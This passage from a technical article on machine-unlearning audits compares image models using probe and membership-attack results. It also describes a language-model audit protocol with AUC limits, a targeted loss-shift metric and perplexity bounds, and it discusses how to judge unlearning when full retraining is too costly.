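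Model B's forget accuracy stays low after the refit, but both probe results match the original model's. The developer probably changed only the head, and comparing the encoder's weights with the original's would confirm or rule this out. The verdict doesn't show that an outsider could recover a cat detector through a service that returns only labels, or with just a few labelled pictures. Those questions matter for concept removal, and answering them requires a test with the same limits as the attacker.

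Model C meets the forgetting target and the membership attack fails against it, but its encoder separates every class poorly. The refit restores only 2 points of accuracy on the other classes, so faulty statistics explain very little of the damage. The model fails on utility, and its low scores are not evidence of selective forgetting. They also don't prove that the cat information is gone, because the probe still labels 46% of cats correctly, against 10% for guessing, and further training might recover more.

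Model D matches the references on every test. This is the best available result for influence removal, but it only means that these tests found no difference. The references' probe results span six points, which could hide a small excess in model D. Another probe, layer or attack might also find a difference in feature directions that these tests don't examine. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, presented at ICML 2026, found that many class-unlearning methods leave subtle traces of the deleted class although they often pass standard tests. If the goal were concept removal, model D could fail, because a probe recognises 77% of cats.

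### A similar audit for language models

Gulati and Wunder follow much of this order with fine-tuned language models. They first check the membership test on retrained models and accept it only if the average AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Then, before judging unlearned models, they measure how much a model's losses change without any deletion. They do this by repeating the original fine-tuning with different random choices and, separately, by giving the model a routine update on 200 new documents.

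Each model must meet the same AUC limits, and its losses must move in the right places. For a set of documents P, Gulati and Wunder define the targeted shift as

(unlearned loss on P − original loss on P) / (retrained loss on F − original loss on F),

where F is the forget set and "original" means the fine-tuned model before unlearning. The shift must be at least 0.5 on the forget set, and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), may rise by at most 10% on retained and test documents.

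Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 on both sets and the retrained model has a loss of 2.4 on the forget set. An unlearned model with losses of 2.3 on forgotten documents and 2.05 on retained ones has shifts of 0.75 and 0.125, so it passes this part. Its perplexity on retained documents rises by about 5%, which is also within the limit. A model whose losses both rise to 3.0 has a shift of 2.5 on each set and fails, because it has become worse on the retained documents as well as the forgotten ones.

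The targeted shift has no upper limit on the forget set, so a model whose losses there are far above the retrained level could still pass that criterion. The AUC limits are meant to catch this, since they reject values that are too low as well as too high. With 200 forgotten and 300 comparison documents, they would also reject about 6% of perfect models because of sampling variation alone.

Gulati and Wunder tested three methods on Llama-3.2-1B: SCRUB, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, and a method that treats forgotten documents as negative examples. No configuration passed all the tests. Someone judging by membership alone would have accepted some severely damaged models. The models were small and the deletions were only from fine-tuning data, so the results are weak evidence about removing documents from the much larger data sets used in pretraining.

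### When retraining costs too much

Gulati and Wunder point out that if a developer has the compute to retrain for a particular deletion request, the retrained model can replace the old one. Retraining is more useful as a control when many requests will follow. The developer retrains for a few representative requests, checks that the tests work on those models, and then uses the tests on approximate unlearning for the rest. This assumes that later requests resemble the ones used for checking. A test that works when the request covers random photographs may fail when it covers a whole class or one person's unusual pictures.

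Some comparisons need only one retrained model. *RULER* (2026) starts the original and retrained models from the same random weights, to reduce differences unrelated to the deleted records. It then measures how similar the unlearned model's features are to the retrained model's, and subtracts the median similarity for retained records from the similarity for deleted ones. A negative result is meant to indicate that the unlearned model still contains information about the deleted records.

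A baseline of zero makes sense when the removed examples are scattered, but it may mislead when a whole class is removed. Yong and colleagues' retrained models had lower CKA similarity to each other on images of the removed class than on retained images, so a perfectly unlearned model could also show a negative difference. *RULER* uses a different similarity measure and matched starting weights, so the size of this effect could differ, but evaluators should check it with a second retrained model before using zero as the baseline.

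An evaluator without a retrained model can still reproduce the shipped scores, refit the statistics and apply a utility floor based on the original model. These steps can expose forgetting held in the statistics and severe general damage. Matching weight hashes prove that the encoder is identical to the original, so unlearning has removed nothing from it. An untrained network, like the one Habbati and colleagues used, shows how much a probe can recover from random features.

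These controls can't show how much information about the forgotten class a properly retrained encoder would contain. If a probe labels 85% of that class correctly, the encoder may have kept far too much, or it may contain only what any good encoder learns from similar classes. For influence removal, the evaluator should report that the encoder result is undetermined. Gulati and Wunder likewise say that an audit without retraining controls provides weaker evidence. For concept removal, the evaluator can still reach a verdict by testing whether the concept can be recovered within the limits chosen in the first step, such as 50 labelled images and two hours of computation.
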